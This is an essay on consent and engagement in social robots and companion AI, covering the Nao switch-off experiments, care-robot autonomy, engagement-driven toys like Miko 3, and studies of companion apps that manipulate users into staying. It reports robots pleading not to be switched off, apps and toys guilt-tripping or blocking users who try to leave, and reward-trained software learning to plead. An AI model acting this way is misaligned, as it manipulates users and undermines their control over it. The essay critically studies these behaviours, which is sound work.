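They accept that no social robot can be completely congruent, and suggest limiting the mismatch to matters that have little effect on consent. For example, a robot cat that seems to enjoy stroking rarely changes an important decision, but if a robot seems to be asleep while it records a family argument, people may say things they would otherwise have kept private, or stay when they would have left the room. The advice is sensible, but designers still have to judge case by case how much mismatch is too much.

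### Films, pets and salespeople

People also respond by instinct to many things they freely choose. They cry at films, give in to a dog that stares at their dinner, and buy from a charming salesperson they know is on commission. If consent were meaningless whenever an influence still works on people who know about it, nobody could consent to these either. Berzuk and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too strong if it covers every emotional response to a robot.

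Unlike a robot, a film ends after two hours and makes no requests of its viewers, who have paid to be moved. A dog does make requests, but only for itself, whereas a robot may make them for the company that sells it.

A salesperson is the closest comparison to a home robot that tries to persuade its user. Berzuk and colleagues point out that a human seller can adjust a pitch to a customer's face, but a robot could combine high-speed cameras with everything the customer has posted publicly online, without any outward sign. A robot also lacks the guilt that may stop a seller from pressing a confused pensioner. The pensioner can walk out of a shop, but a home robot remains where they live.

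These comparisons suggest that a woman can validly consent to a robot that makes her feel welcome when she comes home, but that she has not consented if the robot uses that warmth to steer her towards a purchase she doesn't know it is promoting, or if she cannot easily get away from the warmth.

Knowledge may also be more useful than the title *Knowledge Isn't Power* implies. Someone who knows she finds it hard to send the robot away at night can decide in the morning, when it isn't talking to her, what its bedtime will be. Its cues may still affect her just as strongly, but she has arranged not to face them when she is tired.

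### A robot that asks to stay on

Switching a robot off is the simplest way to stop it, so researchers have studied what happens when the robot objects. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They analysed data from 85 people, nearly all students, with an average age of about 23.

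Each participant spent about ten minutes with Nao, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden experimenter chose Nao's replies. With some people, Nao joked and talked about itself, once claiming to have eaten a pizza as big as itself, while with the others it kept to the task. The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, Nao cried "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was afraid of the dark.

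Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea (30 percent) left Nao on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Among those who switched Nao off, people who had heard the plea hesitated for an average of 10 seconds, and the rest for 4.7 seconds.

The robot's friendliness did not significantly affect whether people left it on. After the plea, people hesitated longer if Nao had been businesslike (14.4 seconds) than if it had been chatty (6.2 seconds). Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst from a businesslike robot was confusing. A robot may therefore not need a long relationship with its user to make her hesitate before switching it off.

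The 14 people who left Nao on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they simply had a free choice, two wondered whether the conversation would continue, two feared doing something wrong, and one was surprised. The plea therefore did not override everyone's judgement in the same way. Leaving a robot on out of curiosity is acting on one's own wish, but a person who does it to spare the robot from fear is acting on a feeling that the robot's false statement produced.

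A later experiment found a similar result when people had clearer instructions. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 participants beforehand to switch the robot off at the end. When the robot asked them not to, 33 percent left it on. People were more likely to leave it on if they had positive attitudes to robots or felt tense or uncomfortable about the request. Every participant heard the request, so the study cannot show how many would have left the robot on anyway, though Horstmann and colleagues' single case out of 42 suggests very few.

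People do not always give in to a robot's pleas. In a 2007 experiment led by Christoph Bartneck, a robot begged to stay on after playing a game with participants, who believed that switching it off would erase its personality. All of them switched it off, but according to IEEE Spectrum, they hesitated for 34.5 seconds if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and for 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Bartneck later told Popular Science that people see robots as "somewhat alive" (*Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*).

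These experiments show that a few words can make some people reluctant to use a working off switch, but not how strong the effect would be at home. The students lost nothing by leaving Nao on, while an owner at home might lose sleep or be recorded for another hour. An owner who hears the same plea every night might learn to ignore it, or might find it harder to resist as she grows attached. Either way, the plea gives her no true information that could help her decide, so a maker that respects her autonomy has no good reason to include it.

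### Nudges from a robot

In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin take the idea of a nudge from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who give the example of cash machines that return the customer's card before the money so that people don't forget the card. A robot can nudge people in more ways than a cash machine can. It can move closer, tilt its head, cross its arms, touch someone's shoulder or speak.

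The same nudge can respect or undermine autonomy depending on who chose its aim. A woman who asks her robot to suggest a walk after lunch is using it to carry out her own plan. If her husband secretly sets up the same suggestion because he thinks she is overweight, she is following his plan without knowing it.

Borenstein and Arkin are especially interested in nudges that benefit someone else. In one example, a robot taps a working parent to draw attention to a child who has been watching television alone for a long time. The child may benefit, but the parent may be startled or feel accused of neglect. They also imagine a robot that smiles when children share toys and looks disappointed when they refuse. They do not settle whether such nudges are acceptable, and note that people disagree about what counts as more ethical behaviour.

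Paternalism means interfering with someone for that person's own good. Weak paternalism prevents harm that the person would have wanted to avoid if she had known the facts or been able to think clearly, as when a robot warns a woman that she has already taken today's tablets. Strong paternalism overrides a choice that someone has made knowingly, as when a robot refuses to fetch biscuits for a man with diabetes who understands the risk. This refusal also goes beyond nudging, because Thaler and Sunstein require that a nudge leave choices that are not "blocked, fenced off, or significantly burdened", and a man who cannot reach the cupboard by himself has lost the option altogether.

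A useful test for manipulation is whether a nudge would still work if its maker explained it to the user. A pill reminder works just as well when the user knows the reason for it, but a nudge that would stop working probably depends on the user's ignorance. The test matters for robots because their subtle gestures may influence people more than a lecture would, a hypothesis Arkin and colleagues were exploring.

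But if Berzuk and colleagues are right that some cues work even on people who understand them, passing this test is not enough, and users also need to be able to turn nudges off. Borenstein and Arkin discuss Pleo, a robot dinosaur that cries as if in pain when someone knocks it over, and ask whether an owner who finds the cries distressing should be able to silence them.

Borenstein and Arkin describe three ways to set up a nudge. With "opt in", the robot nudges only after the user has chosen it. With "opt out", it nudges by default until she stops it. With "no way out", she can stop it only by not using the robot. Opting in protects autonomy best, but people often fail to set up things they would want, such as medicine reminders. A default can help them, though it may also leave them feeling that the technology controls them. Borenstein and Arkin compare the third design to speed limiters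 in cars, which are justified by the good of society. That justification seems weak for most nudges at home, since a user who ignores a suggestion to give to charity, for example, endangers nobody.

A user can in principle choose which nudges a robot may give, which is an advantage over a nagging relative. But this works only if the maker provides the settings and the user is the one who controls them.

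### Reminders, monitoring and reports to relatives

Sorell and Draper worked out what autonomy means for care robots in the European project ACCOMPANY. The project adapted Care-O-bot, a mobile robot that can fetch things and give reminders, for physically frail older people who live alone and can make their own decisions. Sorell and Draper proposed that designers promote six values: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to achieve one's goals), safety, privacy and social connectedness. They think autonomy should normally come first when these values conflict, even before safety.

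Sorell and Draper reason that old age by itself does not remove an adult's right to make mistakes. Someone who would rather risk a week of bruises than stay in a chair is making the kind of choice that people allow a 45-year-old to make. But they think a robot should not obey an order to drop its user over a balcony, because it cannot tell whether she is competent and means it.

In *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) warn that a robot programmed to promote a patient's good might disobey her or intrude on her private life. They ask whether it might even deceive her about a terminal illness.

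In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2016) describe 21 focus groups they organised in France, the Netherlands and Britain to find out what people thought of the values they had proposed. The groups discussed invented cases. The 123 participants were older people, relatives and friends who cared for them, and professional carers.

In one case, Maria, a 78-year-old with leg ulcers, has a robot that reminds her to take her antibiotics, which she appreciates. It also reminds her to raise her leg, which irritates her because she hardly ever forgets and likes to get comfortable first. The antibiotic reminder makes up for a lapse of memory, but the leg reminder interferes with her decision about when to raise it. Sorell and Draper's earlier proposal would help here by letting users disable prompts, such as reminders to use a walking frame, and turn them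 on again later.

Some participants thought it was an advantage that a robot can repeat itself without tiring. Others worried that it could wear a person down until she gave in, which they regarded as coercion. They also feared that Maria might become dehydrated if the robot refused to bring her drinks to make her walk to the kitchen. A few participants noted that the robot's help can also cause problems, because people who stop fetching things for themselves may lose the ability to do so.

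Whether monitoring respects a user's autonomy depends largely on who receives the information. A sensor can alert Maria that she has missed her tablets, leaving her to decide what to do, or it can alert a remote carer. Similarly, if a pipe bursts, the robot can shut off the water and ask the householder what to do next. Sorell and Draper think asking an outsider instead would undermine her autonomy unless she was incapacitated.

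The most difficult questions arise when a robot reports on its user to others. Maria tells her nurse that she is moving around more, but the nurse can see the robot's records, which would show that she is not. One participant found this "very Big Brother-ish" because it seemed designed to catch her lying. The information could help the nurse treat Maria's ulcers better, but Maria may stop trusting a companion that reports on her.

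In another case, 75-year-old Louis falls about once a week and usually gets up with his robot's help. After one fall he lay on the floor for hours and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him for days. They now want the robot to alert them to every fall, and they want to block the poker sites he visits through it. Louis refuses both. Sorell and Draper argue that, as a general rule, a robot should not report on its user without permission, partly because privacy lets people discover their own limits. But they accept that it may sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes.

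A professional carer in one group thought Louis should have to accept the alerts as "the bare minimum" for continued support at home. If he agrees only to keep his home, his consent resembles that of a customer facing a take-it-or-leave-it contract. But his relatives may also decide how much help they can give. A possible compromise is to send an alert only if he has not got up after ten minutes, which would spare him a visit after every stumble and his relatives another week of nursing. This would not address his poker playing, which is a separate matter because his gambling losses, unlike his falls, have not left his relatives nursing him.

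Some participants settled such disputes by appealing to the user's earlier agreement. One said that anyone who chooses to have a robot must "accept the things it does". Another added the condition that nobody had forced Maria to choose between the robot and a care home. Sorell and Draper also suggest that prior agreement could justify a robot that pushes its user through rehabilitation. But a user may agree freely and later change her mind. If Maria accepted the reminders in March and hates them by June, her first answer should not bind her indefinitely.

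The groups tended to agree that autonomy often comes first, with safety as an occasional exception. This gives some support to Sorell and Draper's ranking, but the participants were discussing imaginary robots. The researchers also searched the transcripts for the six values they had already proposed, and did not try to measure how common each opinion was. The framework assumes a user who is mentally capable and lives alone, so it offers less guidance on dementia or on homes with several people.

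### Consent in a shared home

Care-O-bot can distinguish its user from a visitor and give the user's orders more weight. In a shared home, it may be unclear who the user is, and the person who accepts the terms may rarely speak to the robot.

If a son buys a robot for his widowed mother, sets it up on his phone and turns on daily reports about her mood, his agreement to the terms is no evidence that she has agreed. She needs to hear in plain words what the robot records and what he will see, and to be able to stop the reports without asking him. If she has dementia, her son may have to make some decisions for her, but if she pushes the robot away, that is still a reason to remove it from the room.

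Spouses pose a different problem because each has an equal claim to the home. A husband can agree to talk to a robot about his own worries, but he cannot agree to a camera in the kitchen on his wife's behalf. A fair rule would let each spouse refuse to be addressed or recorded by the robot, and would require both to agree before it is used in a shared room. The wife would control her own dealings with the robot, but she would not be entitled to switch it off when it is her sick husband's only company for the afternoon. The rule is harder to apply if the robot cannot listen to him without also hearing her.

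A visitor has not seen a contract and may not realise that the robot can record. For a short visit, it may be enough that the host mentions the recording, a clear light shows when it is on, and the visitor can ask for it to stop. A cleaner or paid carer could lose work by objecting, so their employer should offer to turn off the recording without waiting to be asked.

Children are the hardest case, because a parent's legal consent does not help the child understand the robot. Discussing a Nao robot used with an autistic child, Berzuk and colleagues note that children may tell robots secrets they would keep from an adult, without realising that the robot could pass them on. Explaining the system to the parents would not solve this. The robot is also meant to change the child's behaviour, and Berzuk and colleagues want someone to monitor carefully how far its influence goes.

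A parent may switch off a robot against a child's wishes, just as with a television. Making a child use one is harder to justify, and a child who turns away from it should usually be able to stop, even if the parents have paid for the robot's lessons. Parents can explain the main risk simply, for example by saying "I can hear what you tell it". A five-year-old may soon forget this, but a fourteen-year-old will understand it and may reasonably ask for conversations that her parents cannot hear.

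## How do engagement goals pull against these principles?

An engagement goal conflicts with the three principles because some of the easiest ways to increase use are to deepen a user's attachment, play on her feelings and make it harder for her to leave. This can happen without the maker intending it, if the maker keeps whichever version of the robot people use most or lets software make that choice.

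The best evidence that such methods work comes from companion apps rather than robots. Consumer groups have recorded talking toys discouraging testers from leaving, but they did not measure whether this made children play for longer.

### How makers profit from use

Miko 3, a small wheeled robot for children aged 5 to 10, shows how a company can earn money from continued use. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. The robot costs $199, and a subscription for extra games, videos and branded content costs $14.99 a month or $99 a year.

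A family is unlikely to renew its subscription if the robot goes unused, and Miko 3 has several features that encourage regular play. It gives children a "daily bonus" of gems for each day they use the robot. They can trade the gems for stickers, and the robot also shows them stickers they don't have enough gems for yet. After each conversational exchange, the screen suggests four more questions or activities. The fourth sometimes opens subscriber-only content, and families without a subscription see it too.

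The company can also learn a lot about how children use the robot. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers Miko 3 and two other talking toys, AI toys record when and for how long children use them, and what makes a child engage or stop. In a letter to Miko, Senators Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal point out that Miko 3 contacts the company's servers often and that Miko's privacy policy lets the company collect data on users' "emotional states" (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026).

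With such records, a product team could run an A/B test, in which half the robots use one greeting and half use another, and keep the greeting that leads to longer sessions. The team might run a test every week for a year, varying when the robot speaks first, how sad it looks when left alone and how it says goodbye. If people spend longer with a robot that seems needy, the robot will end up starting more conversations, showing more need and making it harder to leave, though nobody on the team intended this.

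Outsiders can't tell whether anything like this happened at Miko. The company earns money from subscriptions and its robot encourages use, but the consumer groups and the senators cite no internal targets or test results that might show how the robot came to behave this way. Makers generally keep such data private.

Whether more use brings more profit depends on how the company charges. Common Sense Media found that some toys are advertised as always available but limit free use to 30 hours a month. An attached child may reach the limit, and her parents must then pay or disappoint her. With an unlimited subscription, every extra conversation adds to the company's computing bill, so its most profitable customers may be those who are too attached to cancel but seldom talk to the robot. A company that sells a robot outright has less reason to care about daily use, unless it wants data or good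 reviews.

Attachment can be valuable even to a company that gains little from extra minutes of use. Van Maris and colleagues noted in 2019 that people who are attached to a robot find it more usable and intend to use it more. They warned that makers may design robots to elicit attachment because these effects are good for marketing.

Parents pay for AI toys, but many don't want the toys to be companions for their children. In a Common Sense Media poll, 56 percent explicitly did not want this, and only 22 percent did. Even so, Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that 49 percent of 1,004 parents of children up to age 8 had bought an AI toy or were considering buying one.

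### How software learns from engagement

In an A/B test, people write the options and act on the results. Software can take over much of this work through reinforcement learning, in which it tries different actions and comes to prefer those that earn a higher score. Each round has four parts:

- The *state* is what the software knows at that moment, for example that it is 9 p.m. and the user has just said goodnight.
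- The *action* is what the robot does next, such as saying a plain goodbye or pleading with her to stay.
- The *reward* is a number that the designers want to be high, such as the minutes she goes on talking.
- The *update* is a small correction to the software's estimate of how much reward that action brings in that state.

A simple update rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

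Here α is a small number, such as 0.1. If the estimate for pleading starts at zero and the first plea keeps a user for ten more minutes, the estimate rises to 1. If the second plea fails, it falls to 0.9. Over many goodbyes, the estimate settles near the average number of minutes gained per plea.

Suppose that when a robot pleads with users to stay, 30 percent stay for ten more minutes and the rest leave at once. This example is invented, but in an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, 30 percent of people left the robot Nao switched on after it begged them to. Pleading then gains an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes per user, while a plain goodbye gains nothing because everyone leaves. Software rewarded only for minutes of use will learn to plead, even if nobody programs it to make people feel guilty. It gets the same reward whether a user was glad to stay or lost ten minutes of sleep.

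Designers could change this by subtracting λ points for each minute after the user has said goodbye. The three extra minutes would still earn three points but lose 3λ, so the average reward for pleading would be 3 − 3λ. If λ is 0.5, pleading still earns 1.5 points and the plain goodbye earns 0. If λ is 1, the two are equal, and above 1 the plain goodbye scores higher. The threshold would be the same whether pleading worked on 5 percent of users or 80 percent, because each extra minute earns one point and loses λ.

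Later effects can change the threshold. If a plea also made users talk for an average of 1.5 extra minutes the next day, λ would have to exceed 1.5. Suppose instead that one plea in 100 drove away someone who would have talked for another 1,000 minutes. Pleading would then lose ten minutes on average, and even software that counted only minutes would do better with a plain goodbye. The software could learn this only if it tracked users long enough to connect the loss with the plea.

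The penalty also works only if people say goodbye and the software notices. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations across three sets of chatbot conversations, and more often in long ones. Software with this penalty could still prolong conversations by starting a new story whenever the user's answers got shorter, before she said goodbye.

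A robot might plead with its user to stay even if it was never rewarded for engagement. Its language model might have learned to plead from text in which people are often reluctant to part, or its developer might have told it to act like a devoted friend. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether an engagement reward or one of these other causes explains the behaviour of the apps they tested.

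### How use can rise while welfare falls

Even a company that cares only about its users' welfare can go wrong if it judges their welfare by how much they use the product. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

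Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model for online platforms divides a user into two selves. The considered self thinks ahead about the whole session. The impulsive self reacts only to the latest item, such as a video. If it likes that item, the user goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. The researchers treat the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones.

Applied to a woman chatting with her robot in the evening, with each exchange as one item, the model has four quantities:

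- *v* is the average value of an exchange to her considered self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could be doing in that time.
- *q* is the probability, after each exchange, that her considered self wants another.
- *p* is the probability that her impulsive self carries her into another exchange regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

If she uses the robot at all, her averages for a session are:

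exchanges = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term on each line covers the exchanges she wants. The second covers the exchanges after she has had enough, which give her no benefit and each leave her worse off by W.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants five exchanges on average. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

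| Moreishness (p) | Exchanges she wants | Unwanted exchanges | Total use | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | She stays away | – | 0 | 0 |

A company that saw only how much a person used the robot would think the robot was steadily improving, until the person suddenly gave it up. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (the pull to keep going) changes, use peaks exactly where the user's welfare has fallen to zero.

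Moreishness, the quality that makes a robot hard to stop using, is not always bad. A funnier robot may be both harder to leave and better company, so use and welfare can rise together at first and diverge later. Use can also be a misleading measure of welfare even when people aren't acting on impulse, if a product spreads little value over many steps. For example, a robot that needs ten exchanges to set an alarm will record more use than one that needs a single sentence.

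The model fits some owners of home robots better than others because it assumes that people can predict whether a session will be worthwhile. That assumption is why the woman in the example eventually stays away. A young child or someone with dementia may not be able to predict this and could keep using a robot that leaves them worse off. Their use would then never drop, so the company would get no warning.

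The model also treats W as fixed. For a lonely man with nothing else to do in the evening, W is low, so he gives up little by spending an hour in aimless chat, which counts in the robot's favour. But if the robot displaces his friends, W may fall further over the months, and the robot will seem a better use of his time only because the rest of his life has got worse.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

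De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model, GPT-4o, play the user in 200 conversations with each app. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and two researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59 percent of goodbyes, Talkie to 57 percent, Replika to 31 percent, Character.ai to 26.5 percent and Chai to 13.5 percent. The average for these five was 37.4 percent. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that leaving would hurt the companion.

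The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It focuses on well-being and was the only one that sold no premium extras at the time. This fits the idea that business goals influence how an app responds when a user says goodbye, but a single app is weak evidence because it may differ from the others in many ways. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers also chatted with randomly chosen popular characters. Some of these may try to keep the user from leaving because their creators wanted drama.

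To test whether manipulative replies work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study. Participants then had to say goodbye, and the companion gave one of six replies at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye and reply from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

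| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
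| Plea that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting significantly longer than the plain goodbye did. People who received the hint stayed largely out of curiosity, and anger led people to send more messages after all five replies. Enjoyment did not explain the longer chats. Guilt had no measurable effect, perhaps because participants had only just met the companion.

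The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. Participants said again that they were leaving in about three quarters of them, and were polite to the companion in 43 percent. Some people reassured it, and one offered to come back after 8 p.m. An engagement figure would count all these attempts to leave as extra messages.

The backlash gives companies a reason to avoid the cruder tactics. People who read the refusal or the plea were much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. But the hint, which kept people longest, caused no more backlash than the neutral reply, although people rated it as more manipulative. A company that tracked both usage time and cancellations could still find the hint profitable. However, people gave these answers after a single reading, and someone who hears "one more thing" every night may tire of it.

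In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. Its effect evidently does not depend on a long relationship, but the researchers did not test it after weeks or months.

The participants had not chosen when to leave, and the researchers were paying them, so they had little reason not to stay. People who need to be somewhere may be harder to delay. The study also does not show how much a robot's face or movements would add. Its results and the experiments in which Nao begged people not to switch it off make it plausible that a robot's words could delay some people at home, but the size of the effect is unknown.

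### Toys that discourage leaving

Murray and colleagues bought four AI toys but could fully test only three: Miko 3; Grok, a stuffed rocket from the American company Curio; and Kumma, a teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy. Grok and Kumma have a speaker inside and cannot move, but like Miko 3, they use a language model to talk with children.

Miko 3 reacted most strongly when researchers tried to leave. When one asked "Can I go now?", it showed a scared expression, covered its face with its hands and rocked its body as if shaking its head. When asked how it would feel if the researcher went away, it said it "would feel very sad". When a researcher wanted to play with friends, the robot started a nursery rhyme video.

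Grok sometimes said a cheerful goodbye and sometimes suggested doing "something fun together instead". Kumma let the researchers go and reminded them that it would be there whenever they wanted to talk. But Kumma did worst on sexual content in the same tests, so a toy that says goodbye politely may be unsafe in other ways.

Common Sense Media published similar findings in January 2026, from tests of Miko 3, Grem (another of Curio's toys) and a talking toy called Bondu. When a tester using an account for a six-year-old ignored Bondu, it sent several messages to regain her attention. When a tester worried about using it too much, Bondu insisted that it was "real as your friend". Miko 3 agreed to talk all night.

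Some of this behaviour may be due to faults. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the title of a shooting game, so the nursery rhyme video may have been a speech recognition mistake. When one of Common Sense Media's testers pressed the stop button during a song, the robot advised checking with a grown-up and kept playing, and a second press had the same result. A child who wants to leave faces the same obstacle either way, but better speech recognition would fix only a mistake, not a design intended to prolong play.

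Miko told the senators that its robots recognise "explicit stop commands" and that parents can set time limits. The senators replied that, according to U.S. PIRG Education Fund, the limits covered only a companion smartphone app, not the robot, and that parents got misleading information about how much their child used it. They also asked what Miko had done about robots that express disappointment when a user has to leave.

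Curio said it was "actively working with our team to address any concerns", according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. The makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not answer Education Week's questions about Common Sense Media's report.

The tests show that toys on sale have discouraged people from leaving, but not how often, because neither group reported a rate and the toys answered the same question differently at different times. The testers were also adults looking for problems, so the tests don't show whether a child would ignore Miko 3's sad face or stay with it every evening.

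Still, Miko 3's reactions are hard to reconcile with the principles. Like Nao's plea, a scared face gives a child no good reason to stay. A child who likes the robot may feel responsible for comforting it, and so stay with a machine when she wanted to go and play with her friends.

### When is use a good sign?

A robot can only help people if they use it. Meng and colleagues accept that any programme with children requires engagement, and that robots may be unusually good at holding a child's attention through predictable feedback, games and novelty. Van Maris and colleagues similarly argue that people who are attached to a robot use it more and so get more from its practical help.

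Therapy, lessons and exercise depend on people coming back after the novelty has worn off. Suppose a woman has to do 20 minutes of exercises a day after a knee operation. A robot that gives up when she sighs in the second week will not help her much. If she has asked for encouragement, the robot can reasonably urge her to finish the last five minutes, and even award her gems for a week without a missed day. Once she has finished, it has no such reason to keep her talking for another half hour. Minutes of exercise are a fair measure up to the amount her physiotherapist advised, but the physiotherapist can learn very little from minutes of conversation.

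Low use can be a warning that a robot is dull, unreliable or hard to operate. It can also mean that the robot has done its job, as with the families who used the reading robot Luka less once their children could read by themselves. High use is even harder to interpret, since children who kept Qrobot made less social progress than those who gave it up.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, a company that maximises use will also come close to maximising welfare if nothing it offers is very moreish and everything it offers has roughly the same value per item. Suppose p never exceeds 0.1, v always stays within 0.05 of 2, and a session lasts five exchanges when welfare is highest. Then maximising use lowers the user's welfare by at most about 0.7 points from a best case of about 5. A robot that only reads out recipes or bus times might meet these conditions, but one that tells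 cliffhanger stories or looks hurt when its user leaves probably would not.

The model also suggests that companies should look at how often people come back, as well as how long they stay. The considered self decides whether to start a session, while the impulsive self can prolong it. If sessions get longer but fewer people return, the product may be holding people against their better judgement. This comparison is less informative for a robot that starts conversations itself, because the user may not have chosen to begin. A daily bonus also makes it less informative, since a child may come back for the gems rather than the robot's company.

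Companies can also use engagement to make misleading claims about benefits. In their letter, the senators quote a claim on Miko's website that children who "actively used" the robot for three months improved their speaking proficiency by at least 55 percent, and ask whether a study supports this. Even if the figure is accurate, it leaves out children who lost interest, and most young children speak better after three months anyway.

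## What should a robot do when the principles conflict?

Even a robot with no engagement goal can face situations where attachment, autonomy and emotional needs seem to call for different responses. Four cases show how far they really conflict. The first three adapt scenarios that Abbo and colleagues wrote for their pilot study, in which a small robot called Misty had to follow one rule in each. The fourth comes from dementia care, where staff already face it.

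### A lonely user asks the robot to say it loves her

In the original scenario, COVID restrictions had confined a student to a room with a robot, Misty, and the student had become attached to it. Misty was not allowed to declare love. It was scripted to reply that it appreciated the student's care but was only a robotic assistant and did not feel emotions as humans do.

A designer worried about attachment would keep this rule, because a declaration of love could deepen a one-sided bond in someone with little other company. Autonomy supports both sides. The user is an adult who has asked to hear the words, but if she believes them, she may base other decisions on a falsehood. For example, *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robot coaches for older adults, mentions a concern that some people may fear their robot will forget them while they are away.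 She needs emotional comfort, which a bare disclaimer does not provide. An engagement goal would favour saying "I love you", especially when she was about to leave.

The most defensible reply is honest about what the robot is and also responds to her loneliness. The robot could say, "I can't feel love, but I can keep you company. You've been on your own all week. Shall we call your sister?" Misty's scripted reply was accurate but did not address her loneliness.

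Arnold and Scheutz discuss a related case in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017). A resident of a senior centre has been confiding in a robot, and staff notice that his mood has improved. One evening he asks it to keep a health matter secret from his family and doctors, although staff rely on the robot to report signs of illness. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that it may be better for the robot to state the limits of its confidentiality, and perhaps disappoint him, than to avoid a necessary conflict for the sake of an imagined bond. The same reasoning applies when a user declares love for a robot, because a small disappointment now is better than a larger one after the user has come to rely on something untrue.

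But some users know that a robot cannot love them and would still enjoy hearing that it does. If a woman asks her robot to play the lover in a story she made up, it deceives nobody, and refusing would be paternalistic. The risk is that she gradually stops treating the story as fiction, which the robot may be unable to detect. A reasonable rule would allow the fiction if she started it and can easily end it, and would require a truthful answer whenever she seriously asks whether the robot loves her.

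### A user who asked for daily coaching refuses today

In Abbo and colleagues' second scenario, a runner does not want to do her first training session for a marathon, and Misty's rule is not to force her. The conflict would be sharper if she had asked for daily coaching a month earlier, because her autonomy would then seem to be a reason to honor both that request and today's refusal.

Respect for her emotional needs requires the robot to consider why she is refusing. She may be bored, upset or ill, and the robot may not be able to tell which. Attachment matters because the robot could use her fondness for it to pressure her, for instance by saying she has let it down. Boch, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Metal Flesh*, cite research suggesting that people follow robots' instructions more readily than other people's. This may help someone make a difficult change of habit, but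 they warn that it could also become undue influence, especially over people who have nobody else to discuss their choices with.

An engagement goal could lead the robot to press her too hard or give up on the exercise too easily. If a workout lasts 20 minutes and a chat on the sofa lasts an hour, a robot rewarded for minutes of use would get more reward by suggesting the chat.

The robot can justifiably remind her of her goal once, offer something easier and then accept her answer. It might say, "You wanted to be ready for the race in June. Would ten minutes be enough today?" If she says no, the robot ends the session. If she refuses every day for a week, the robot should ask whether she still wants the plan.

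A machine is sometimes right to put a person's longer-term aim above what would suit her at the moment. Arnold and Scheutz describe a vehicle for child patients. Automatic obstacle avoidance would suit a child in the short term, but the system gives priority to the therapists' aim of improving the child's steering, and the child can understand how it works. This example supports a robot coach that leaves the hard work to its user, but not one that makes her train after she has said no. If the runner wants more pressure, she could ask the robot in advance to try twice before giving up, but she should be able to cancel that instruction at any time, even in the middle of an argument with it.

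### A poor singer asks for an honest verdict

In the third scenario, the user has just sung very badly and wants the truth. Misty had a rule against saying that the performance was bad. Abbo and colleagues based this rule on the principle of respect for emotional needs, so an honest answer would count as a breach of empathy.

Someone who asks a robot for the truth about her singing may be hoping for praise, but she may also want to improve, and reassurance won't help her do that. Autonomy clearly favours honesty, since she needs accurate information to decide whether to pay for lessons or sing at her cousin's wedding. Attachment also gives some reason for honesty, because if her robot admires everything she does, she may come to prefer it to friends who sometimes criticise her. But a harsh verdict may hurt more if it comes from a robot she loves.

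A robot with an engagement goal would tend to flatter her and ask for another song. Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a language model trained to be warm might flatter her even without such a goal.

The robot should give an honest answer that is specific, useful and limited to what it can judge. It may measure pitch well, but it probably can't reliably judge whether a voice is moving. It could say, "Your timing was steady, but you were flat through most of the chorus. Try it a little lower." This respects her feelings through its tone and by starting with what she did well, without changing the verdict.

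The right answer depends on what she is really asking. If she comes in laughing after karaoke and says "How was that?", she may not want an analysis, so the robot can ask whether she would like notes on her singing. If she has had terrible news that day, it can offer to go through the details tomorrow. The robot can give either reply without telling her she sang well.

### A person with dementia believes a robot pet is alive

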